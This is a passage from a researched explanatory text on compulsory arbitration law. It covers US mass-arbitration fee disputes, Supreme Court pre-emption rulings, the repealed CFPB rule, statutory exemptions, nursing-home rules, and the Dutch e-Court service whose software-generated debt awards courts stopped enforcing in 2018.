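Fletcher's second reason was broader. The Supreme Court had upheld class waivers in *Concepcion* partly on the ground that Congress in 1925 had in mind arbitration between two parties, not group proceedings. Because New Era was running a group proceeding, the panel held that the FAA did not protect it. California was therefore free to apply the rule against class waivers that *Concepcion* had struck down. Judge Lawrence VanDyke agreed with the outcome on this ground alone. He remarked that the Act would not protect a clause sending disputes to a winner-take-all game of ping-pong just because the clause called the game arbitration.

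Live Nation (2025) petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court, arguing that the ruling put the Ninth Circuit at odds with five other appeals courts. New Era also filed a brief in the case, *Live Nation Entertainment, Inc. v. Heckman* (2025). The justices declined the case without comment on 6 October 2025, according to Claims Journal's *Live Nation Rejected by Supreme Court in Consumer Antitrust Case* (2025).

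*Heckman* has not ended mass arbitration rules. Class Defense Blog's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Arbitration Agreement Adopting New Era's Mass Arbitration Rules* (2024), written from the business side, argues that the decision depends on features peculiar to New Era's rules, and courts may well read it that way. *Update on Heckman v. Live Nation* (Decter and Devlin, 2024) reports that a district court enforced another set of mass arbitration terms within two months of the decision. Ticketmaster itself moved to JAMS in August 2025 but kept compulsory arbitration, the class waiver and confidentiality, according to TicketNews' *Supreme Court Rejects Live Nation Appeal, Forcing It to Face Antitrust Lawsuit* (2025).

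### California's thirty days

None of this helps a claimant whose opponent does not pay. In 2013 about 2,800 Chipotle workers brought a class action, and a court sent them to individual arbitration. Chipotle then failed to pay its share of the filing fees, and six years later no arbitrator had heard any of the claims. California's legislature cited the case when it passed a law against such delays in 2019. Under the law, if the company that wrote the clause does not pay within 30 days of the due date, it breaches the agreement, and the worker or customer can go to court or continue the arbitration. A judge must also make the company pay the expenses that its breach caused. The couriers asked Alsup to apply the law to DoorDash, but it had taken effect on 1 January 2020, a few weeks too late for them.

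Companies repeatedly asked providers for extensions, so in 2021 the legislature made invoices due on receipt and required both sides to agree to any delay. Appeals courts then enforced the deadline strictly. One company lost its right to arbitrate because it paid six days late, even though its lawyer had been affected by a natural disaster. Another lost its right because a payment it had mailed in time arrived two days late.

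Dana Hohenshelt, a sanitation worker at Golden State Foods, said the company had fired him for reporting sexual harassment. A year into his arbitration, the arbitrator sent the company invoices for $32,300 and $11,760, on top of a $7,000 deposit it had already paid. The total of $51,060 for one worker's case suggests what DoorDash might have owed beyond its filing fees. Golden State missed the deadline, which its lawyer blamed on his upcoming paternity leave and the arbitrator's notice that she would be away. Hohenshelt asked to return to court.

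The company argued that the FAA pre-empted the deadline, since no other kind of contract becomes unenforceable because a payment is slightly late. The California Supreme Court's *Hohenshelt v. Superior Court* (2025) upheld the law by five votes to two, by interpreting it more leniently. A company now loses the right to arbitrate only if its failure to pay was wilful, grossly negligent or fraudulent. A company that made an honest mistake can keep its arbitration clause if it compensates the other side for any harm. The court sent the case back for a judge to decide whether Golden State had an excuse, according to GMSR's *Hohenshelt v. Superior Court*. Justice Carol Corrigan, in a dissent summarised by Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), argued that even the more lenient version was pre-empted because it treated arbitration agreements differently from other contracts.

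The majority also stressed that 30 days is only a default and that the parties may agree to a different period. In practice the employer writes the agreement, and Hohenshelt had signed his form before his first day. The justices left open whether an agreement can exclude California's payment rules altogether. DLA Piper's *California Supreme Court clarifies FAA preemption, relief from forfeiture* suggests that employers consider specifying which procedural rules apply.

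Stern (2026), in *Forcing arbitration fee payments in 30 days now requires court review*, expects the decision to weaken the pressure claimants can apply in mass cases. Judges must now hear evidence about why a payment was late, when before they only had to check that it was. Stern, a former consumer lawyer who now works as an arbitrator and mediator, cites a later appeal, *Wilson v. Tap Worldwide*, in which the employer paid late and kept its right to arbitrate. But a company that refuses by email to pay, as DoorDash did, would have trouble calling that a mistake. DLA Piper's *California Supreme Court upholds California law imposing mass arbitration fee payment deadline* (2025) still warns businesses that they must pay large fees at once or risk sanctions and a class action.

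### Who could change the price

When companies tried to escape the fee rule, judges in California and New York enforced it. The rule worked because companies owed a fixed sum on every claim, whatever its merits, and because a few law firms could afford to find thousands of claimants and prepare their cases. It did not require couriers or customers to have understood the clause when they accepted it. The rule gave Amazon's customers back a right to sue that the Supreme Court had allowed companies to take away.

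The claimants could not keep the rule in place, though. The AAA could lower its prices, and a company could name another provider or give itself a longer deadline, all without asking the claimants. Horton expects the cost of mass filings to make companies more interested in software that decides cases cheaply.

The law firms and many of the people they signed up gained from mass arbitration, but nobody can say by how much because most settlements are private. A person with one small claim and no law firm is in about the same position as in 2018. Refunding her would still cost the company less than arbitrating, but this helps her only if she knows that she can file.

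## Laws that tried to limit arbitration clauses

Businesses and arbitration providers could rewrite the fee rules without asking claimants. Only a legislature or regulator can set a limit that a company cannot drop from its next contract, and many have tried. The FAA has overridden most of the state laws. Congress has made exceptions to the FAA for car dealers, soldiers, home buyers and people who allege sexual harassment, but not for most workers and consumers.

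### What a state may not do

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law. In *Southland v. Keating* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) binds state courts as well as federal ones. Since then, whether a state's rule survives has depended mainly on section 2 of the FAA, which lets a court refuse to enforce an arbitration clause only on grounds that would undo "any contract".

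Suppose Ruth's state voids every contract term in tiny print. If her phone company printed its arbitration clause that way, she isn't bound by it. The Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) allows this because the rule applies equally to other terms, such as cancellation fees. If the state voided only arbitration clauses in tiny print, the FAA would override the rule, however sensible it was.

Montana had a law of the narrower kind, which made arbitration clauses unenforceable unless a notice in underlined capitals appeared on the first page of the contract. In April 1988 Paul Casarotto signed a franchise agreement to open a Subway shop in Great Falls. Its arbitration clause was on page nine, in ordinary type. When Casarotto sued in 1992, the state's highest court let the case proceed. It reasoned that the law did not forbid arbitration and only made sure that people agreed to it knowingly.

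The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one in *Doctor's Associates, Inc. v. Casarotto* (1996). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out that Montana did not require first-page notice of other terms, so it had singled out arbitration. Citing a legal treatise, she wrote that states may not require "greater information or choice" for arbitration agreements than for other contracts. A signature shows real consent mainly when the signer had information and a choice, and after *Casarotto* a state could not require these for arbitration alone.

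Montana may have lost less than it seems, because few readers in the St. John's experiment realised what an arbitration clause could do, even when it was in bold capitals. But the ruling also barred states from requiring stronger measures of the same kind, such as a separate signature or a spoken explanation.

Casarotto's lawyer suggested that Montana could avoid the problem by requiring all unexpected terms in standard contracts to be conspicuous, and then applying that rule to arbitration clauses. Ginsburg replied that the Montana court had announced no such rule, and did not take the idea further. Montana's judges later tried a similar approach. According to a 2013 petition to the Supreme Court, published by the law firm Gupta Wessler, they enforced most standard terms that a customer could reasonably expect, but applied a ten-factor test to decide whether she had knowingly given up her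 right to go to court. The same year, in *Mortensen v. Bresnan Communications*, the Ninth Circuit held that the FAA pre-empted Montana's approach because it burdened arbitration clauses more than other terms.

### A daughter's signature in Kentucky

Olive Clark and Joe Wellner moved into a Kentucky nursing home in 2008. Olive's daughter Janis and Joe's wife Beverly filled in the paperwork, using powers of attorney, documents that let one person act for another. Each also signed an arbitration agreement. Both residents died the next year, and their families sued the home, alleging that poor care had caused the deaths.

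Kentucky's highest court let the lawsuits go ahead. Under the state constitution, the right to a jury is "sacred" and "inviolate", and the court held that nobody could sign it away for another person unless the power of attorney specifically allowed this. The judges tried to make the rule sound general by adding that it would also stop a representative from consenting to an arranged marriage or binding someone to personal servitude.

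In *Kindred Nursing Centers L. P. v. Clark* (2017), Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, rejected Kentucky's rule that a representative needs specific permission to agree to arbitration on someone's behalf. She wrote that Kentucky might as well have applied the rule to "arbitration agreements and black swans". She found nothing to suggest that a representative needed such permission to settle a lawsuit or agree to a trial without a jury, though both also give up the right to a jury trial. Kagan concluded that states may not discriminate against arbitration covertly by disfavouring contracts that share its defining features.

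The families also argued that the FAA applies only once a valid agreement exists, so states may decide how people enter into one. Kagan answered that a state could then declare everyone incompetent to sign an arbitration agreement, which would make the Act meaningless. This is a strong argument against a rule that extreme, but it is less convincing against Kentucky's, which any family could have satisfied by adding a sentence to the power of attorney.

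Her opinion still allows state judges to announce a new rule in an arbitration case, provided that it really applies to contracts generally. She also sent the Wellner case back, because the Kentucky court had read Joe's document as not covering arbitration in the first place. The Kentucky judges stood by that reading later in 2017, so Beverly could continue her lawsuit but Janis could not.

### California's attempt to punish the employer

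California's legislature wanted to stop employers from making arbitration a condition of a job. Governor Jerry Brown vetoed a bill in 2015 and another in 2018, saying the later one "plainly violates federal law". His successor, Gavin Newsom, signed a third version, Assembly Bill 51 (AB 51), in 2019.

AB 51's drafters had noticed that the Supreme Court's cases all concerned agreements that a state had refused to enforce. The law therefore left signed agreements enforceable and instead made it a misdemeanour for employers to require workers to give up "any right, forum, or procedure" for certain employment claims, or to retaliate against anyone who refused. It also treated an opt-out as a requirement, because the worker would have to act to keep her rights. No other measure described here dealt so directly with the use of silence as consent. A state senate committee's report stated that the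 bill "successfully navigates around" the Supreme Court's rulings.

Business groups sued before the law took effect in January 2020, and a federal judge blocked it. In September 2021 a panel of the Ninth Circuit lifted the block. The same judges unexpectedly withdrew their opinion in August 2022, according to the Wage Hour Blog's *Ninth Circuit Holds California Mandatory Employment Arbitration Ban Is Invalid* (2023). In February 2023 they ruled two to one for the business groups. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) notes that Judge William Fletcher had changed his mind. A year later he wrote the opinion that released Ticketmaster's customers from arbitration under New Era's rules.

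In *Chamber of Commerce of the US v. Rob Bonta* (2023), Judge Sandra Ikuta wrote the Ninth Circuit's majority opinion rejecting California's AB 51. The law did not ban arbitration by name, but it penalized employers for requiring workers to give up the right to sue, which anyone who agrees to arbitrate must do. California lets employers insist on other terms, such as pay and drug rules, but had made an exception for this one. Signed agreements remained valid under AB 51, but the court reasoned that the threat of prosecution would discourage employers from offering them. A federal appeals court in Boston had rejected a similar scheme for stockbrokers in 1989, calling that state's argument "too clever by half".

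The majority conceded that section 2 did not directly apply, since California was not refusing to enforce any arbitration agreement. It relied instead on the Act's broader purpose, which it took to be encouraging arbitration. Judge Carlos Lucero disagreed about that purpose. According to the court staff's summary of his dissent, the people who enacted the FAA assumed that agreements to arbitrate would be voluntary. Ikuta replied that a contract can be "consensual" in law even if one side accepts bad terms because it has less bargaining power.

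The 1923 hearing supports Lucero, since AB 51 would have made Piatt's assurance to Senator Walsh part of California law. But a lower court has to follow the Supreme Court's later decisions, including *Concepcion*, and those support Ikuta.

States can still use their general contract law against arbitration clauses, as California did against Ticketmaster, and a rule about paying arbitrators on time survived in a weakened form. California's 2026 law on arbitrators and AI will have to avoid singling out arbitration agreements. But a state that wants people to choose arbitration freely would have to require the same freedom for every other non-negotiable term, which no legislature is likely to do.

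### The Bureau's rule and the tie-breaking vote

A federal regulator avoids this problem because its rules are also federal law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued its rule on arbitration clauses in July 2017, after receiving more than 110,000 comments on its proposal.

The CFPB's rule would have let companies keep their arbitration clauses but not use them to block class actions (CFPB, 2017). Customers with individual disputes would still have had to arbitrate, so *The Senate Just Voted To Protect Banks From Class-Action Lawsuits* (2017), a Reuters report in Fortune, was inaccurate in calling the rule a ban on forced arbitration clauses. The rule would also have required companies to send the Bureau their arbitration claims and awards, with personal details removed, and the Bureau planned to publish them from July 2019. Before the rule, outsiders had depended largely on California's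 disclosure law to learn how consumers fared.

Fifteen days after the Bureau issued its arbitration rule, the House voted 231 to 190 to cancel it, according to EY's *Senate clears measure overturning CFPB's arbitration rule, 51-50* (2017). Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets simple majorities in both chambers cancel a recent regulation. The Senate split evenly on 24 October, and Vice President Mike Pence cast the deciding vote. President Trump signed the resolution a week later, even though the Bureau's director, Richard Cordray, had appealed to him personally.

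The rule would have covered only agreements made after 19 March 2018, according to the CFPB's official notice of removal, *Arbitration Agreements* (2017). It was removed before that date, so it never protected any customers.

The vote also limited what the Bureau could do later. Arnold & Porter's *CFPB's Arbitration Rule Repealed* (2017) explains that the Bureau may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress specifically authorises it. In 2023 consumer advocates asked for a rule requiring meaningful consent to arbitration in consumer finance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) argued that the 2017 vote barred this rule too. This is debatable, because a rule about how customers agree to arbitrate is not obviously the same as a rule about class actions. No new rule followed, so no court considered the Chamber's argument.

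### What the car dealers won

Car manufacturers began putting arbitration clauses into their contracts with dealers in 1987. Many states passed laws against this, but the courts struck them down. Virginia's motor vehicle commissioner refused to approve a contract that Saturn, a General Motors brand, offered its dealers, because the dealers could not reject its arbitration clause. A federal appeals court overruled him in 1990.

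The dealers then went to Congress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Report 107-266* (2002) described them as "virtual economic captives" of the manufacturers, who offered contracts on a "take it or leave it" basis. It gave the example of a Virginia truck dealer, in business for 42 years, who refused to accept new terms that included eight-hour Sunday shifts in the parts and service department. The manufacturer ended his franchise. The state agency refused him a hearing because of the arbitration clause, and he decided he could not afford to arbitrate.

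In November 2002 President George W. Bush signed a law that lets dealers and manufacturers arbitrate only if both agree in writing after the dispute arises. Such a post-dispute agreement is the freest of the five degrees of choice. The law also requires the arbitrator to explain the award in writing. The Congressional Research Service (2002) counted nine arbitration bills in that Congress. Five concerned employment and others concerned consumer credit, but only the dealers' proposal became law.

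Chiappa and Stoelting's *Tip of the Iceberg* (2003) explains how car dealers got the bill passed. The National Automobile Dealers Association (NADA) made it their top priority. When it stalled, dealers across the country contacted their members of Congress, and the text went into a large spending bill for the Justice Department. The Senate version had 67 cosponsors from both parties, according to ProPublica's *Motor Vehicle Franchise Contract Arbitration Fairness Act of 2001* (2001). NADA's chairman, quoted in F&I and Showroom's *President Signs NADA Voluntary Arbitration Bill* (2002), called it the association's biggest legislative victory "in at least 50 years".

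Chiappa and Stoelting, two lawyers critical of the law, observe that courts would almost certainly have struck it down if a state, rather than Congress, had passed it. The same wording failed in Virginia.

They also doubt that dealers needed the help, because dealers run complex businesses and have lawyers, and few had signed the clauses. Senator Jeff Sessions, who opposed the bill, attached a Chamber of Commerce table covering about 27,300 dealerships, of which some 1,900, or 7 per cent, had binding clauses. The committee countered that almost every major manufacturer used arbitration in either its main contract or a side contract, and the Chamber's table left out the truck makers. By either account, dealers were less tightly bound than mobile phone customers later were.

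Some dealers imposed the same kind of clause on their own customers. The committee thought this was uncommon outside Alabama, but Chiappa and Stoelting describe it as frequent. Senator Russ Feingold, one of the bill's sponsors, said it troubled him. Public Citizen wanted Congress to protect dealers only if they stopped forcing car buyers to arbitrate, but the law contains no such condition. The dealers' lawyers opposed a 2008 bill that would have restricted arbitration clauses in car sales. In a letter described in F&I and Showroom's *National Association of Dealer Counsel Opposes Automobile Arbitration Fairness Act* (2008), they distinguished car sales from franchise contracts, in which one side dictates the terms. That distinction may be weak when the car buyer is also given a standard form.

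Dealers had one argument that most consumers lack, because many states had set up specialist boards to hear their disputes, which gave them a better alternative to arbitration. But the committee rested its case mainly on unequal bargaining power, and that argument is stronger for a person buying one car than for a business selling hundreds.

### Soldiers, home buyers and harassment claims

In 2006 Congress banned arbitration clauses in many loans to members of the armed forces and their families, and capped the cost of those loans at 36 per cent. Earlier that year the Defense Department had reported that predatory lending was harming military readiness, a finding that was hard for lenders to dispute.

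Congress banned arbitration clauses in home mortgages in 2010, in the same statute that required the Bureau to study their use in the rest of consumer finance. The ban changed little for lenders, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy a large share of American mortgages, had stopped buying loans with such clauses in 2004. Lenders that wanted to sell loans to them had already given up arbitration.

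Gretchen Carlson, a former Fox News presenter, led the campaign behind the most recent exemption. She sued the network's chairman, Roger Ailes, for sexual harassment in 2016 and then spoke publicly about the arbitration clause in her contract. Other women's accounts during the #MeToo movement drew attention to how private arbitration could keep harassment cases quiet. In 2022 the House passed the Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act by 335 votes to 97, and the Senate passed it by voice vote.

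The 2022 Act lets a person who alleges harassment or assault disregard an arbitration clause and a class waiver, though both stay in the contract. A judge decides whether the Act covers a dispute, even if the contract leaves that question to the arbitrator, as most of the clauses in Horton's sample did.

The Act applies to a "case" that relates to a harassment dispute. In *Johnson v. Everyrealm* (2023), Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan held that "case" means the whole lawsuit, so a man who alleged harassment, race discrimination and unequal pay could bring all his claims in court. Many judges have followed that reading. Engelmayer also held that the Act did not help another Everyrealm employee, because her harassment claim was too weak to go forward. Without that limit, any worker could escape arbitration by adding a baseless accusation. In another 2023 case, *Mera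 v. SA Hospitality Group*, a judge sent a restaurant worker's wage claims to arbitration because they had nothing to do with the harassment he alleged.

The Act covers disputes that arose on or after 3 March 2022, and appeals courts have interpreted that limit generously. In *Olivieri v. Stifel* (2024), the appeals court in New York applied the Act to harassment and retaliation that began before that date and continued after it. The same month, in *Famuyide v. Chipotle*, the appeals court in St. Louis applied it to a 2021 assault because the worker and the company were not yet in dispute when the Act took effect.

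Transport workers have an older exemption, in section 1 of the FAA. On 5 November 2026, Constitutional Law Reporter reported that the Supreme Court had unanimously affirmed the exemption for "last-mile" drivers, who carry goods on the final leg of their journey.

Bills to extend protection to other people have not become law. The Forced Arbitration Injustice Repeal Act, or FAIR Act, would void pre-dispute arbitration clauses in employment, consumer, antitrust and civil rights disputes. The House passed it in 2019 and 2022 with almost no Republican votes, but the Senate did not vote on either version. Two of the 2022 Act's sponsors, Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Lindsey Graham, have proposed similar treatment for age discrimination claims, the kind Robert Gilmer tried to bring.

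### Nursing homes after 2019

The agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, which pay for much of the country's nursing home care, can limit arbitration clauses by attaching conditions to its payments. In 2016 it barred homes that accept federal payments from signing any pre-dispute arbitration agreement with residents. The industry sued, and a federal judge in Mississippi blocked the rule before it took effect.

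The agency's 2019 replacement rule allows arbitration agreements but forbids nursing homes to require one as a condition of admission or continued care. Staff must explain the agreement in a way the resident understands, and the resident or her representative must confirm that she understands it. She can cancel within 30 days. The agreement may not discourage her from talking to inspectors, and both sides must agree on a neutral arbitrator and a convenient place.

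On paper, the 2019 rule meets all three tests of consent. The resident should know what she is signing, she can have the same bed without signing, and the home may not turn her away for refusing. AB 51 had similar requirements for California workers. Nursing homes in Arkansas and elsewhere challenged the 2019 rule too, but a federal appeals court upheld it in *Northport Health Services v. HHS* (2021). The court reasoned that the rule does not invalidate any agreement and only sets conditions for receiving federal money.

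There is little good evidence on whether the rule has changed what residents do. Homes must keep signed agreements for five years, so an inspector could compare the number of agreements with the number of admissions. If nearly every new resident still signs, the right to refuse probably has little effect. Experience with opt-outs suggests that few people will cancel within the 30 days allowed. Relatives often sign on the day of the move, as Janis Clark did, when they have more urgent concerns than a future lawsuit.

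A home that breaks the rule can face fines or lose its federal payments, but the agreement does not become void for that reason alone. This limit saved the rule in court but also weakens it. A daughter whom staff wrongly told to sign may still have to arbitrate unless she can persuade a judge that the agreement fails under ordinary contract law.

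## Automated debt arbitration by e-Court in the Netherlands

e-Court, a private online arbitration service in the Netherlands, handled about 20,000 debt claims in 2017, most of them by software. It relied on a Dutch rule that gives consumers a month to opt out of arbitration, starting when the company announces that it wants to arbitrate. Consumers therefore know what the dispute is about when they decide, unlike American nursing home residents, whose 30 days to cancel an arbitration agreement start when they sign it. In early 2018 the courts stopped enforcing e-Court's awards, and it suspended its work.

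### From notaries to arbitration

e-Court opened in 2009 and at first took many kinds of civil dispute, including employment cases. Its rulings had the legal form of "binding advice", a contract in which both sides agree to accept a third party's decision. A Dutch creditor cannot send a bailiff to seize wages on the strength of such a contract, so notaries recorded e-Court's rulings in deeds that bailiffs could enforce. Bauw (2018), in *Geschillen als handelswaar* ("Disputes as merchandise"), explains why this failed. The government objected in 2011 that customers had not chosen e-Court deliberately and of their own free will, which a Dutch notary has to make sure of. The professional bodies for notaries and bailiffs then forbade their members to take part.

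e-Court turned to arbitration, and from 2014 it accepted only debt claims. An arbitration award needs no notary, because a court can give permission to enforce it. Customers still agreed to e-Court in the same way as before, through a company's standard terms.

By January 2018, according to e-Court, 94 per cent of Dutch health insurers had put its arbitration clause in their terms. Bol.com, a large online shop, had done so too. Health insurance is compulsory in the Netherlands, so nobody could avoid the clause by going without a policy, and few could by switching insurers. Netjes and Lodder (2019) defend the service in *e-Court*, but even they doubt that people accept an arbitration clause voluntarily when 94 per cent of the contracts they need contain one. Their defence depends on debtors having a month to change their minds about arbitration.

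Nobody outside e-Court knows exactly how many cases it handled. Sander Dekker, the minister for legal protection, asked for the number, but e-Court refused to provide it, calling it commercially sensitive. In his written answers to parliament, *Vragen van de leden Van Nispen en Jasper van Dijk* (Minister voor Rechtsbescherming, 2018), he reported that the insurers using e-Court had each sent it between 6,500 and more than 20,000 cases in 2017. That fits a total of 20,000 only if the total excludes many people who paid or settled after the first letter.

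Insurers saved money by using e-Court for larger debts. An ordinary court charged a company €119 to bring a claim of up to €500, and €476 for one of up to €12,500. e-Court charged €85 before tax, and the court's permission to enforce the award cost another €124, for a total of €209. The ordinary court was cheaper for a debt of €400, but e-Court cost less than half as much for a debt of €900. e-Court was not faster, as Van Gelder notes in *Online Dispute Resolution* that it promised an award within eight weeks, while the local courts took six on average.

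### A month to choose a judge

Dutch law treats an arbitration clause in a consumer contract's standard terms as unfair unless the company gives the consumer at least a month, after invoking the clause, to choose the ordinary court. If Ruth lived in Utrecht and refused to pay the €240 for roaming, her month would begin with the letter demanding arbitration rather than on the day she opened her account. She would still have to opt out, but the Dutch rule meets the test of knowledge far better than the American versions do. When the government was drafting the rule, the NVvR, the Dutch judges' association, asked whether a month would protect consumers enough.

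The month does not create an arbitration agreement where none exists. In 2011 the court in Almelo refused to enforce an award against a customer whose contract had never mentioned arbitration. e-Court had argued that he accepted by not answering its letter, but the judge replied that "inaction is simply not equal to implied acceptance". The legal news site Advocatie names the phone company T-Mobile and a water company among the creditors that lost this way. A year later the same court accepted a clause that a company had added to an existing contract, because the company had told the customer about the new terms and he had not objected. The insurers used this method, which is close to what Bank of America tried in 1992 and the California judges rejected in *Badie*.

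The 1993 European directive on unfair contract terms lists arbitration clauses that stop consumers from going to court among the terms that may be unfair. Judges must look for unfair terms even when the customer raises no objection or never appears, as the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed in 2013.

The other directive, from 2013, deals with out-of-court schemes for consumer complaints. A consumer's agreement to use such a scheme, made before any dispute, does not bind her if it would take away her right to sue. That comes close to what Senator Walsh wanted. But the directive does not cover cases that a trader brings against a consumer, and Netjes and Lodder confirm that it did not apply to e-Court. It therefore protects a customer who complains about a bill, but not one whom the company pursues for not paying it. When the European Commission proposed a revision in 2023, it included a right to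 have a person review any automated outcome. This right was also meant for people who use the directive's schemes, and e-Court's debtors did not use them.

### From the letter to the award

Suppose Pieter owes his health insurer €900 in unpaid premiums. The insurer hands the debt over in a batch with hundreds of others, and GGN, a firm of bailiffs, sends him a letter that begins with a call for arbitration. Under the fifth point, he reads that he may choose the district court instead by writing to GGN within a month. GGN also tells him that he can avoid e-Court's fee by paying within two weeks, and that going to court would cost more.

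The warning about cost was accurate. In either forum the loser has to pay the winner's costs, so if Pieter chose the court and lost, he would have to reimburse the insurer's €476 court fee instead of e-Court's €85 fee. This gave people a reason to stay with e-Court unless they were sure they owed nothing.

If Pieter does nothing, e-Court gains the power to decide his case when the month ends. The first round runs from 9 a.m. on a Monday to 5 p.m. that Friday, and during it he can upload a defence, or send one by post if he has no internet access. e-Court picks the arbitrator, whom he can challenge within three days. According to Netjes and Lodder, either side had until Wednesday to ask for a hearing, but Van Gelder reads the 2017 rules as allowing one only if both sides asked or the arbitrator wanted it. If Pieter thinks the insurer owes him €300 for physiotherapy, he cannot bring that claim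 to e-Court, because only the companies could file there. He would have to take it to court or to a separate complaints body for health insurance.

If the debtor sends a defence, both sides get a second week to answer each other, and then a human arbitrator reads the file and decides. Only 12 per cent of debtors replied.

Software handled all the other cases. It identified the parties, checked e-Court's authority to decide and its compliance with its own rules, picked a template, chose a verdict and produced the signed document. It also had to establish that the claim was not unjust or unlawful, which it did by looking for unusual patterns, such as very old debts, very large ones, or a series of tiny claims that might mean a company was running up costs.

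An arbitrator first read the company's standard terms and checked that the arbitration clause was valid, after which the computer could process claims. Because Dutch law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person, e-Court issued each automated award in an arbitrator's name, but that arbitrator made only random checks. Neither the software nor the arbitrator could determine whether Pieter owed €900, because they had the insurer's figures and nothing from him.

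Acting for the insurer, the arbitrator then asked a court, usually the one in Almelo, for permission to enforce the award. A judge briefly checked for defects such as a missing arbitration agreement, an award without reasons or a breach of public policy.

### The investigations of January 2018

In one week of January 2018, the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* published an investigation by the journalists' collective Investico, and the television programme *Nieuwsuur* broadcast a report. André Moerman and Bart Houkes, who give free legal advice to people with money problems, had just published a critical study, "Justice to order?! Stop commercial justice".

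The father of one debtor, Dennis, told the reporters that the letter had not made clear to him that they could still get out of the procedure, and that e-Court posed as a real judge. An arbitrator, Blokland, reportedly said that he never spoke to the parties, did not check their documents and signed awards without looking at them. In another case, GGN reportedly charged €133 for the summons after two weeks and started the procedure after three, when the debtor still had a week left to choose the court. Moerman said that the people who came to his colleagues for help were often unable to conduct a case online. Outsiders could not check the awards because e-Court published neither its decisions nor a list of its arbitrators.

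Frits Bakker, who chaired the Council for the Judiciary, called e-Court an "intransparent black box". Four months earlier he had argued that a robot judge could work quickly, efficiently and cheaply.

Dekker replied to parliament on 16 April, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2018). He welcomed digital arbitration in principle but was concerned that e-Court left some decisions entirely to software, because European data-protection law generally lets people refuse such decisions. He also questioned whether a clause that only the insurer could use was valid, and he did not know how far e-Court checked for unfair terms. He wrote that GGN had broken the clause if it really had started a case after three weeks. e-Court told him that its software made this impossible, and he did not establish who was right.

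The minister was firmer about the bailiffs. No law required e-Court to summon debtors through a bailiff, so the summons was not an official act and the bailiff could not charge the debtor for it. Even Netjes and Lodder agreed that e-Court had to change this. For someone in Pieter's position, a charge of €133 would have exceeded e-Court's own fee. Two days after the minister's letter, e-Court issued a press release headlined with his appreciation for its work.

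### What e-Court could say for itself

Netjes and Lodder had largely agreed with Moerman and Houkes before they studied e-Court's procedure. They concluded that it met the fair-trial standards of the European Convention on Human Rights and that most of the criticism was political.

The best argument for e-Court is a comparison with the ordinary courts. When a debtor does not respond to a claim in an ordinary court, the registry calculates the sum by computer, checks a few claims at random and gives the judge a decision to sign. Debtors may get only a week's notice of the hearing. e-Court gave them more than a month, and its software screened every claim. The comparison is fair for the calculations, but a Dutch judge also has to apply consumer law to each case and does not depend on the insurers for her work.

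Bauw thinks e-Court did depend on the companies that supplied its cases. He says it had commercial contracts with them, so an arbitrator who rejected too many claims could put the next contract at risk. e-Court denied having such contracts or being financially dependent on the insurers, but it would not explain how it covered the €124 enforcement fee out of the €85 it charged. Netjes and Lodder see no explanation except that the companies made up the difference, and probably paid more than that, which is hard to reconcile with the denial.

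The evidence that debtors were content comes mostly from people with an interest in the scheme. GGN reported that only five people in 33,000 cases had complained that they did not understand the process, and that debtors agreed payment plans three times as often as in court cases. The payment plans may show a real benefit, since a plan is usually better for someone in debt than an award. The complaint figure is weaker evidence, because people who do not understand a letter seldom write in to complain. The claim that nobody had ever proved one of e-Court's calculations wrong comes from an article that its founder co-wrote, and it concerns only the arithmetic, not whether the debts were real.

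e-Court also accused the judges of protecting their income. The lawyer Matthijs Kaaks estimated that the courts made about €200 million a year from 400,000 uncontested debt cases, each of which cost them €12 to process. On his own figures that is too high. Even if every creditor had paid the €476 fee, the surplus would have been about €186 million, and at €119 it would have been €43 million. Either sum is large enough to make the accusation worth taking seriously, though it has no bearing on whether Dennis's father understood the letter.

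Nobody has published how many debtors used their month to choose the court, so the opt-out cannot be judged by its results. The letter mentioned this right, and Netjes and Lodder call it clear and not misleading. But they accept that people may be too overwhelmed to read as far as point five of the letter, and conclude that silence is too weak a basis for giving up such an important right. They wrote that e-Court should ask debtors for explicit consent if it ever resumed.

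### The judges stop signing

The courts were able to stop e-Court because they controlled enforcement. Without a judge's permission, the insurer could not enforce an award against Pieter. But the Almelo court had been giving that permission for years, and members of parliament asked whether it had done so after only a quick check, against a national recommendation. Dekker did not say whether it had. He confirmed that judges disagreed about how closely to examine e-Court's awards, and that each was free to depart from the recommendation.

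The judges' power to refuse to approve awards worked as a safeguard once journalists and welfare advisers had given them a reason to use it. They could use it because Dutch judges must raise consumer law on their own initiative. Their refusal came too late for debtors when the court had already approved the awards against them. American judges have far less room to refuse, and the National Arbitration Forum stopped handling consumer cases only after a state sued it.

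In April 2018 the local court judges decided to put questions to the Supreme Court the next time e-Court asked for permission to enforce an award. They were likely to ask whether software could decide uncontested cases, whether an arbitration clause in consumer terms was valid, what reasons an award must contain and how thoroughly a court should review it. According to Bauw, e-Court then withdrew all its pending requests. In May Buitenweg, an opposition member of parliament, proposed in *Motie van het lid Buitenweg* (2018) that judges should not approve any digital award without examining its substance.

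e-Court did soon bring a test case, but it chose a strange one. The award concerned a debt dispute that e-Court's founder and her mother had with their own health insurer, CZ, and one of e-Court's arbitrators had decided it. The founder was also the director of the company that administered e-Court's cases. On 15 June 2018 the district court refused permission, because it was not satisfied that the arbitrator had been impartial and independent. It would not refer the questions either. Ribbers (2018), in *Commercialia Handelsarbitrage*, explains that e-Court was acting on behalf of both sides, so the case had no defendant who was unconnected with the party making the request. Dekker reported the outcome to parliament in October, in a second letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2018).

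e-Court was still closed when Netjes and Lodder published their article in 2019. They thought Dutch judges had too much at stake to rule on a competitor and wanted the EU's Court of Justice to answer the questions instead. By then no higher court had decided whether an arbitrator may sign awards that software has written.

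## Two public tribunals that began with consent

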